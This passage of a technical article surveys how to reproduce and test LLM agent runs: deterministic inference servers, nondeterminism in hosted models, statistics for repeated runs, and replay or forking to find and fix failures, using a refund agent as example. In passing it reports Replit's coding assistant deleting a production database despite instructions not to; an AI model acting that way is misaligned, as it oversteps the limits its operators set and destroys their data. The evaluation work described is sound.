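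DeepSeek-AI calls the remaining overhead for attention "negligible", but gives no measurement with that claim. For matrix multiplication, it replaced NVIDIA's standard library with its own and says its library matches or beats the usual technique of splitting sums in most major scenarios.

This can be reconciled with the 56% loss, because Gond and colleagues measured general-purpose kernels that lacked many of the optimisations in NVIDIA's library. On one matrix multiplication, those kernels reached only 37% of the library's speed. The researchers concede that better kernels may be feasible but expect the work to be extensive and specific to each model and chip. DeepSeek-AI did that work for its own model. A company that serves one model to millions of people can justify the expense more easily than a shop that wants to check its refund agent.

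### Keeping the batch the same shape

Zhao and colleagues avoid new kernels by exploiting a weaker property that most standard kernels already have. A kernel is position-invariant if moving a request within a batch of fixed size doesn't change its result. For any reordering P of the batch,

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X).

If every batch has the same size, position invariance is enough. The CoRun system therefore always generates tokens in batches of 256 and fills unused places with dummy tokens. Prompts vary too much in length for this, so CoRun processes each one alone. It also stops the attention kernel from splitting texts during generation, because the kernel isn't position-invariant when it splits them. The proof is by induction, like the one for exact replay, but over tokens instead of events.

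In one measurement with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. A test of CoRun's determinism ran 32 prompts on each model, once alone and once in a batch of 32, and got identical tokens and probabilities. Each reply had at most eight tokens, which is too short to show a divergence like the one in the Feynman answers, which agreed for 102 tokens. Comparing the probabilities bit for bit partly makes up for this, since it reveals a difference long before a token changes.

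The dummy tokens waste computation when the server has few requests. With one active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once it padded the batch to more than 64 places. An engineer who re-runs one agent session on an otherwise idle machine is in this situation, because the session makes most of its model calls one after another. CoRun is much better suited to evaluating hundreds of sessions at once.

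BlockLock, the system by Qi and colleagues, fixes the shape of smaller groups of requests. In its main mode, it puts the same number of requests in every group (four in the timing tests) and pads each prompt to a standard width. The kernels therefore always receive data of the same shape, even when the other requests in the group change in content and length. On a single GPU, BlockLock reproduced the same tokens in every comparison, compared with 52.59% for ordinary batching.

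BlockLock added 0.5% to 0.8% to the running time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM. vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the running time. BlockLock's slowdown grows when short prompts share a group with long ones. On a sample of code-editing requests, BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

These low figures come with a narrower guarantee. BlockLock isn't guaranteed to give the same reply in a group of four as in a group of eight, so a server whose load varies must either wait until a group is full or fill it with dummy requests. The timings exclude any such waiting. Qi and colleagues also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, with which LLM-42 had the most trouble.

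### Do the deterministic modes work?

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that a server varies other things besides its batches. It may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks, and it may reuse stored results or delete and recompute them. They call inference deterministic only if, despite all this variation, every run with the same model, deployment, prompt and initial sampler state produces bit-identical scores at each position it reaches.

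They tested the special modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, each with the FlashAttention 3 and Triton attention kernels. Three of the four combinations passed every comparison on Llama3.1-8B, but all four failed in every category on Gemma3-4B. The table gives the number of comparisons in which all the scores matched.

| Server and attention kernel, on Gemma3-4B | Different batches | Prompt cut into different chunks | Text read at once or generated token by token | Stored computation reused |
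|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and most of these differences would leave the chosen token unchanged. But differences between reading and generating matter for checking a log. The quickest way to check a recorded reply is to give the model the prompt and reply together and calculate all the scores in one pass, whereas the original server generated the reply one token at a time. If the two methods add numbers in different orders, a genuine record can fail a bit-for-bit check.

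Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof in two parts. The first part covers the program that schedules requests and manages stored computation, and shows that the scores depend only on the request's own tokens, provided the kernels behave as specified. The second part shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order whatever the batch. Vosti also selects its kernels once for a given model and GPU, and never changes them in response to load.

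Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and in a simulated agent workload of six-turn conversations it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it shows only that the results repeat. Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition. Vosti also runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

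### Outside the guarantee

All of these guarantees assume a fixed deployment. Zhao and colleagues' list of what must stay the same includes the model's weights, the GPU type, the kernel versions, the number format and the way the model is divided among GPUs. A change in any of these can alter the order of addition or the rounding. One group has developed kernels that give the same result however many GPUs share the model, but most of the other conditions have no such remedy.

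To recompute the refund proposal two years later, the shop would therefore have to keep the model weights, the old server software and a GPU of the same type. That may be reasonable for a bank with a legal duty to explain its decisions. For most other organizations, it is a lot of trouble when the event log already contains the proposal.

A customer of a hosted model can't keep any of these things, and once the provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it again unless the weights are public. Providers promise little in their documentation, as Anthropic's warning about temperature 0 and Cohere's about seeds show. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 guide to its seed parameter as evidence that outputs can differ even with a fixed seed. They also cite a study by Atıl and colleagues in which every hosted model tested gave varying outputs under supposedly deterministic settings.

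Gond and colleagues think the overhead may explain why deterministic inference remains largely confined to debugging and verification. If so, the lower-overhead methods of 2026 could make providers more willing to offer it. To make a useful promise of reproducibility, a provider would have to do more than accept a seed. It would also have to name the exact model and serving configuration behind each reply and keep that configuration available for as long as customers might want to check. For now, anyone who needs bit-exact replies should plan to run a model with public weights on their own machines.

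### The clock and the tools still vary

Suppose the shop does all this and its model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and seed. The model then becomes part of the fixed program f in the induction for exact replay. The event log could leave out the proposal at event 2 and the closing message at event 7, since the model can produce them again.

The log would still need the other three outside values (the clock readings at events 1 and 5 and the order details at event 4), which the model does not influence. A live re-run the next morning would end at the first gateway check even if the model proposed the refund in the same words. Bit-exact inference also guarantees the same reply only to the same prompt, so a new date or order status in the prompt can change the reply.

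Recording the model's replies would still make sense, because a replay can then read them from the log without needing a GPU. Recomputing them would be an optional way to check the log.

Reproducible inference is more useful when an engineer changes something, because no log contains the model's answer to a new prompt. A fixed seed keeps the sampler's noise the same before and after the edit. In the store-credit example, an edit that narrows the gap between the two totals by less than 0.36 does not change the choice, so a different choice means that the edit changed the scores.

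A different result after a prompt edit doesn't show that the edit fixed anything. Even an irrelevant change of wording shifts the model's token scores slightly, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens and alter the rest of the run. If the agent offers store credit under the old prompt and a refund under the new one, the engineer has learned only what each prompt does with that seed, and another seed might reverse the results.

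## The case for running the agent many times instead

An engineer who wants to learn how often the agent offers a refund and how often it offers store credit has to run it many times, either with different seeds or with ordinary random sampling. A thousand exact replays of one refund proposal provide only one observation of the model, and so do a thousand runs with one fixed seed on a reproducible server.

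The shop will handle thousands of complaints, so before deploying the agent it needs to know what share of customers will get money they aren't entitled to. One good session is weak evidence, since an agent that misbehaves in 40% of its runs still produces a good session 60% of the time.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent promises a refund without looking up the order in 5% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that 20 of them all miss this behaviour is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of runs n must satisfy

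1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The engineer therefore needs 59 runs. For something the agent does once in a thousand runs, the same formula gives 2,995.

The same calculation, worked backwards, shows that a short series of identical results rules out little. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent each request to a model five times in a day. If all five answers are identical, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a changed answer is no more than about 45% per run, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

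Comparing two versions of an agent can take many more runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on 500 software issues, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. If an engineer edits a prompt and sees a two-point gain after one pass through the benchmark, the gain may be due to chance. With typical variation, each version needs about nine passes for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement at the 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 passes per version.

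The engineer also has to decide which differences count. Mandl and colleagues treat two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that the next step of the process uses. For the refund agent, those properties would include the amount and whether the payment happened before the expiry, but not the wording of the apology. A test that compared whole replies would therefore make the agent look far more erratic than it is.

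### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

In practice the success rate is unknown and has to come from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is

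pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is one third.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. Suppose one agent succeeds 75% of the time on each of two tasks, while another always succeeds on one and succeeds half the time on the other. Both average 75%, but pass^4 is 32% for the first agent and 53% for the second. The second agent is easier to use because the shop can give the unreliable task to a person.

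The 2024 results for GPT-4o show this kind of concentration. The model solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview, in the harness used for its training, had a 34.4% chance of solving a task in one attempt, a 52.9% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. A developer with a good automatic test can keep trying until a patch passes, so the 52.9% matters most. The 15.5% matters more to a shop that pays out on the first attempt.

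Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the score measures consistency separately from ability. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. They propose that companies require a minimum consistency before moving an agent from trial to production.

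### Hosted models at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a model's output repeatable, so it doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15% between runs. When GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions with a few worked examples in the prompt, it didn't produce the same text in all ten runs for any question, and it chose the same answer every time for only half of them. A small Llama model running on the researchers' own GPUs, without the usual serving optimisations, gave deterministic results.

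Hosted models still varied in their output two years later. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through two routes each. The models had to judge whether the documents for a medical device met a requirement, and quote their evidence. Each of the 14 deployments received 70 prompts, five times a day for two days. All 14 gave differing output for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

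Most of these models can no longer run at temperature zero. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that used it, changed its verdict within a day on four of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Reducing the models' reasoning didn't help. Through OpenAI's service, GPT-6 Luna changed its verdict on 42 prompts with reasoning switched off, up from 14. As a control, Suzuki ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a server with batch-invariant inference, and all 700 outputs were identical.

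Seeds are no more dependable on hosted services. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that none of four repeated calls to a hosted model, with the same request and seed, reproduced the original reply. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. Four calls are a small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

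For every prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on a given day, but one or two verdicts changed overnight. Runs made in a single session therefore aren't always independent, so the sample sizes above can be too small. Spreading the runs over several days is a simple precaution.

Some of the variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six different versions of one program across 50 runs at temperature zero, but all six scored the same for how much required material the model had preserved.

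A test meant to predict a deployed agent's behaviour should use the deployed settings, even when temperature zero is available. If the agent samples its replies and offers store credit 40% of the time, a test that always takes the top-scoring token may never produce that offer. *GYROval* (2026) describes an example by Evan Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises a model's expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. In Bjarnason and colleagues' simpler harness, by contrast, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero.

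### The same decision by a different route

Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* presents the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which measures agreement between runs separately for decisions and for steps. The current version analyses 2,957 runs on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent looks into a transaction alert and dismisses it, escalates it or asks for an investigation. In data operations, the agent repairs, escalates or quarantines a faulty record.

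The tests covered seven models in 12 combinations of model and task. Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-OSS 20B and Granite 3.3 ran locally, eight times per case. Two Gemini models and two Claude models ran on their providers' servers, three times per case. For some of the combinations, the table gives the percentage of cases in which every run agreed.

| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
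|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compliance, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Compliance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Data operations, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Data operations, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Data operations, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

In compliance triage, GPT-OSS sometimes used the same sequence of tools and then decided differently.

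The rows are not directly comparable, because the more times a model is run, the less likely all its answers are to match. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, k runs all agree with probability 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Qwen's scores are therefore better than they look next to Claude's.

When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's reply, it used a default, which was "quarantine" for data operations. The logs don't show when this happened, so the three matching "quarantine" decisions about the trade with a negative price could include defaults.

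DFAH also defines support by evidence as the share of checkable claims in an output that are supported by information retrieved during the run. DFAH doesn't measure this share, because the logs don't consistently contain the tools' results. Khatchadourian's earlier workshop abstract reported much broader results, covering three tasks, 12 models and 74 combinations at temperature zero, with 8 to 24 runs each. It also reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness to evidence, and estimated that the largest models needed validation samples 3.7 times as large.

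The current version drops the correlation, the sample-size estimate and the third task, whose totals and labels were inconsistent. It also discloses that the requests to Claude never set a temperature, and that the "faithfulness" score in the original logs recorded only whether a decision matched a label written in advance. The study therefore provides no evidence that more consistent agents are better grounded.

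Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) repeated the two tasks in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, this time recording the tools' inputs and results. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs of a case shared the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% shared the most common full path. In one case, all three Claude runs called the same four tools in the same order and escalated. But one run searched the earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

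High agreement doesn't show that the records are complete, either. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record in a separate set of 48 runs, the agreement scores stayed perfect.

### Live tools or frozen tools

If the tools are live, two runs may differ because of the model or because of changes in the outside world. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes a live re-run from a controlled replay, in which the model is live but the tools return results from frozen data or by a fixed rule. A controlled replay is not an exact replay, because the model generates new replies. The tests of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were controlled replays. Each tool's result depended only on stored data and the agent's input, so the differences in the agents' paths came from the models and the services running them.

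Suppose the shop runs its refund agent 20 times with live tools, and seven runs end without a payment. The model may have offered store credit, or a slow lookup may have let the approval expire. If the test instead fixes the starting time at 14:29:50 and the lookup at five seconds, the gateway allows every refund the model proposes in time, so a run without a payment reflects the model's behaviour. The engineer can study slow lookups separately in a simulator, without paying for model calls.

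The resulting rate applies only to the frozen conditions. The test needs a realistic mix of customers, orders and delays to predict what will happen in the shop. It also has to restore the data after every run, or the second run starts with an order that the first has already refunded.

### Rare incidents, costs and side effects

Repeated runs are a poor way to investigate a particular incident, whereas replaying its event log reproduces it on the first attempt. The late refund in the earlier simulation example happened about once in 3,600 cases, so an engineer would need about 10,800 live runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even then, it would be a different late refund and might have a different cause.

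Statistics can extend a small test to rarer events, within limits. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability pᵢ that request i produces a harmful reply. Over n requests, the chance of at least one such reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 requests will probably find none, while a million requests will almost certainly produce at least one. The researchers measure this probability, p, for each test request, convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to forecast the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

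When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and a line through ten points is sensitive to which requests were in the test. Most of the experiments used probabilities that the researchers could calculate directly from the model's token scores. This isn't possible for an agent run with many tool calls, so estimating a small probability means running the agent many times.

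Running an agent many times gets expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run, so 59 runs of one such task would use about 25 million. Suzuki's requests were much shorter and cost $1,291 in total, but the expense still limited the test to five runs per prompt each day.

Re-running an agent on live systems can also do damage. For example, 59 runs could pay the same customer 59 times. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Measuring how often that happens on a live database would risk another deletion. Repeated runs therefore need a disposable copy of the data and a simulated payment service, and the measured rates may be wrong if these behave differently from the real systems.

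## Does replay find the cause of a failure and test the fix?

An exact replay always ends in the same failure, so to find the cause, an engineer has to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that a label on a finished transcript can't distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely occurred in the same run. Readers also disagree about which step was to blame. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 failed runs in which earlier annotators had named the decisive mistake, and found the answer uncertain in 14.

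Most experiments on this question fork a recorded run. The replay serves recorded values up to a chosen step (the prefix), the tester changes that step, and the agent continues with a live model and live tools (the continuation). In the refund example, a tester could restore the run up to the model's proposal, replace the proposal with a request for the order details, and see what the agent does next.

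### Restoring a failure

*Repair or Resample?* tests forking on SymFail, a dataset of annotated failures from three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One). Each framework ran 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. For each failure, three people independently marked the earliest step at which someone could have corrected the error, and a fourth made the final choice. The three agreed on the step in 74% of cases.

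The replay system, SymTrace, serves the recorded replies up to the marked step and runs that step and everything after it live. The researchers replayed each failure three times this way and also reran each task three times from the start. The same failure came back in 80.78% of the replays and 67.97% of the reruns. It came back in all three attempts for 52.43% of the failures with replay and 41.42% with rerunning.

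All 6,159 reused steps matched the originals, so a faulty prefix doesn't explain the missing 19%. One reason for the gap is that SymTrace reused only two or three steps in 71% of cases. In those cases, its lead over rerunning was 9.8 percentage points, compared with 25.7 points when it reused nine or more steps.

The marked step also runs live, so the model can make a different mistake there. In one task, three replays restored identical prefixes and then produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because there had been too many requests. A language-model judge compared the failures, and an audit of 72 of its judgements confirmed five mistakes, all of them reproductions it had missed.

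The guarantee for a SymTrace prefix rests on much the same premises as the induction for exact replay, such as unchanged code and a complete record. A fork also requires the tester to restore the data in external services, because its live part can depend on changes that the prefix only appeared to make. For example, if the replay returns a stored receipt for a refund, the payment service has no record of that refund, and a live agent that looks it up will find nothing. The researchers kept all 536 failures whether or not they met this condition, so unrestored data may account for some of the variation.

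*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how easily a restored state can be slightly wrong. Liu and Lu re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. In 25 of the 29 runs that didn't match at first, the first difference was in text about the expiry of login tokens, and 24 of those 25 still ended with the right database and test results. The different text is harmless when the remaining code is fixed, but a live agent might react to it.

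Two restored runs can pass all three checks and still behave differently. In one such pair, one reconstruction held twenty different login tokens and the other held the same token twenty times. Liu and Lu then ran a short program on both that logged out with the current token and tried to add a playlist with the first token. The reconstruction with different tokens added the playlist, but the other rejected the request because logging out had cancelled its only token.

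Comparing restored copies only with each other can miss errors in the saved state. *Attributing Agent Failures* describes a test in which the copies always matched one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference.

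Replaying a run unchanged before forking it is a practical precaution. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to the company's replay tool Kitaru, tells users to stop if the unchanged replay doesn't reproduce the original run, because no fork from that recording can be trusted.

### A repair or a second chance?

A failed agent may succeed on its second attempt without any change. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. When the SymTrace researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of them failed at least once. A success after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change helped, unless the tester knows how often the agent would have succeeded without it.

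Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, restored failed runs to the point just before a local error and continued them with either a corrected step or, as a matched control, the original one. On multiple-choice exam questions, AG2's maths agents recovered in 1% of cases with the original step and 42% with the correction. On GSMPlus, a set of school maths problems, the rates were 42.1% and 49.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the control, the correction would have looked slightly more effective on GSMPlus than on the exam questions.

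This makes some earlier results hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues edited one message or plan in a failed run and let the agents continue, three times per edit. About 18% to 28% of these attempts succeeded on web tasks, and 49% on GSMPlus with AG2. They did not rerun the failures without an edit for comparison. Given Huang and colleagues' 42.1%, much of the 49% may come from trying again rather than from the edits, though the failed runs came from different models.

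*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a rule that is even more sensitive to chance. Under this rule, a step counts as a cause of the failure if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. If an agent recovered by itself 28% of the time, five useless replacements would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%, so a harmless step would usually count as a cause.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the control into the score. A model reads a failed run from a simulated shop's back office, then names one step t and one replacement action a′. The tester restores the run, continues it five times with the replacement and five times with the original action a, and calculates

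repair effect = (successes with a′)/5 − (successes with a)/5.

When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, although no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

In one case, the agent had issued several refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes without the change. Nobody could have learned from the transcript that acting on this plausible diagnosis would make the results worse.

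A failed repair doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong either, because the agents may not have carried it out. Ma and colleagues reject a diagnosis only if the agents made the edit and still made little progress. In one case, the researchers told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for doing so. On the two harder sets of web tasks, 58% and 67% of the diagnoses remained inconclusive.

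### Is SymTrace's repair result fair?

*Repair or Resample?* compares six ways of repairing the 536 failures. The most successful is suspicious-node intervention, in which fixed rules flag steps with visible symptoms, such as a repeated action or an ignored error, and a language model confirms or rejects them. SymTrace then restores the run up to the first step with a high enough score and gives the agent an instruction that describes the symptom and the evidence for it.

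| Method | Information added to the task | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun from the start | None | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun with self-reflection | The failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with a critic | The failed answer and standard criticism | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step | A general request to recheck the step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step | A general request to recheck the step | 1 | 3.73% |
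| Replay to a suspicious step | The symptom and evidence from the record | 1 | 20.15% |

The rerun methods get up to three attempts, but they never see the record of the failed run, whereas the winning method tells the agent what went wrong and where. A more informative comparison is with replay from a random step, which gave the agent only general advice and repaired 3.73% of the failures. Most of the gain must therefore come from choosing the step and describing the problem. The experiment changed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test a full rerun with the same evidence in its prompt, which might have done nearly as well.

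The number of model calls raises another doubt. Rerunning failed to repair 499 cases, which at three attempts each should have taken at least 1,497 attempts, but the researchers captured only 1,021 model calls for this method. Either some calls weren't captured or many attempts ended before reaching the model, in which case rerunning didn't get three full chances at every case. The suspicious-step method used 1,328 calls.

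Some of the failures may also have had little to do with the agents. In two of the four cases the researchers present in detail, the shop's web address was still a placeholder, so the agent couldn't look up the orders it needed. And a correct final answer doesn't prove the fault is gone. One task asked how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. On a rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that it relied on general historical patterns, because it still hadn't found the weather data.

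### Looking for the decisive step

*Causal Agent Replay* looks for the step responsible for a failure but does not propose a fix. It keeps the actions before step k, has the same model choose again at step k, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure still occurs. If a new choice at step k often avoids the failure, that step influenced the outcome.

Redrawing a step also redraws every later step, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the failure. For example, a support agent might look up an order, decide to grant a refund it shouldn't, and then call the refund tool. If the model makes that bad decision half the time and the tool call always follows from it, redrawing the decision avoids the refund in half of the continuations. Redrawing the harmless lookup also avoids it in half, because the model then has to make the decision again, so the two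 steps look equally important.

The paper's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose measured effect is clearly above zero. In this example, redrawing the tool call changes nothing, so the rule selects the decision before it.

This rule finds the last point at which a new choice could still have saved the run, which isn't always where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would repair the run. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure may care more about step 5, even if the rule selects step 40.

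Sometimes two steps cause a failure only in combination. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. In its test case, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome is therefore

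- 1 if both original steps stay in place,
- 0.3 if only one does,
- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither does.

Keeping one step raises the chance by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the other is redrawn, and by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the other stays in place. Each step's share is the average of these, 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, the difference in the chance between keeping both steps and redrawing both. The software estimated the shares as 0.44 and 0.45, and estimated a share of about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

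So the arithmetic works on synthetic cases with a known answer, but the paper has no comparable test on real agent failures, where nobody knows the true shares. It also excludes tools with real side effects. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer runs the software has to estimate the shares from a sample.

### Testing new code against an old mistake

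Many fixes change a tool or a check, not the model. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, describe an agent that is asked to sell $1,000 of stock and enters 1,000 as the number of shares. At $190 a share, it sells $190,000 worth. The fix adds a check to the order tool that refuses such an order. Running the agent again is a poor test of the check, because the model may enter the right quantity this time.

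Full replay in Chronicle can't test the fix either. It returns the recorded output of every boundary, including the order tool, so the tool's new code never runs. Cut-point replay lets the tester choose which boundaries run live. The tester can run the repaired tool live and give it the model's bad order from the record. The test passes if the tool blocks the sale.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including a refund whose amount was based on an order number and a deleted production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit. A test that served every boundary from the record failed on all three versions. Recording made no detectable difference to the speed of a small local model, whose calls took about three seconds each.

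They also checked how sensitive the tests were by automatically making 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as turning > into ≥. The cut-point tests gave a different verdict for 51 of these changes, and the fully recorded tests gave the same verdict for all of them.

Of the 141 survivors, 110 could not be killed with these recordings because they either altered code that the recorded input never reached or changed a check without changing its result on that input. For example, if the recorded order is far above a limit, > and ≥ both block it. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. None of the survivors let the recorded unsafe action through.

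Chawla and Koul acknowledge that they wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so six out of six correct results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch elsewhere. All the incidents have three steps and use simulated models, without loops or retries. Chronicle detects when a recorded boundary occurs more or fewer times than before, but not when two different boundaries swap order.

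### The late refund as a test

Suppose the refund harness lacks its second gateway check and pays a customer at 14:30:05, five seconds after the approval expired. The engineer adds the missing check and turns the recorded run into a cut-point test.

| Step | Source during the test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First clock reading | Record | 14:29:50 |
| Model's proposal | Record | Refund $40 |
| First gateway check | New code | Allow |
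| Order lookup | Record | The order's details |
| Second clock reading | Set by the engineer | 14:30:05 |
| Second gateway check | New code | Deny |
| Payment | Simulated payment service | Must not happen |
| Closing message | Live or scripted model | Not checked |

The log has no value for the second clock reading because the old harness read the clock only once. If the log stores a timestamp with each event, the engineer can set a manual clock to the time at which the lookup finished. Reusing the only recorded reading, 14:29:50, would make the gateway allow the payment, so a correct fix would fail the test. Reading the system clock would be worse. In a test run the next day, the gateway would deny the payment even if the engineer had mistyped the deadline as 14:40:00, so a faulty fix would pass.

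The payment also has to run live, against a simulated service. If Chronicle served the payment from the record, it would report an error when the expected payment didn't occur, even though the fix is meant to prevent that payment. Using a real payment service would be dangerous if the fix didn't work. ZenML warns that Kitaru passes tool calls to live tools by default, so a replayed refund "refunds the card again".

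Passing this test shows that the new code stops this late refund. A gateway that denied every refund would also pass, as would one that still paid at exactly 14:30:00, because the recorded refund comes five seconds later. The engineer also needs a recording of an on-time refund and a test with the clock set to the exact deadline.

### When one run is enough

The refund test needs only one run, because the model's proposal is fixed and the gateway code is deterministic. Testing claims like "the new check stops the payment that went wrong" requires the fixed prefix.

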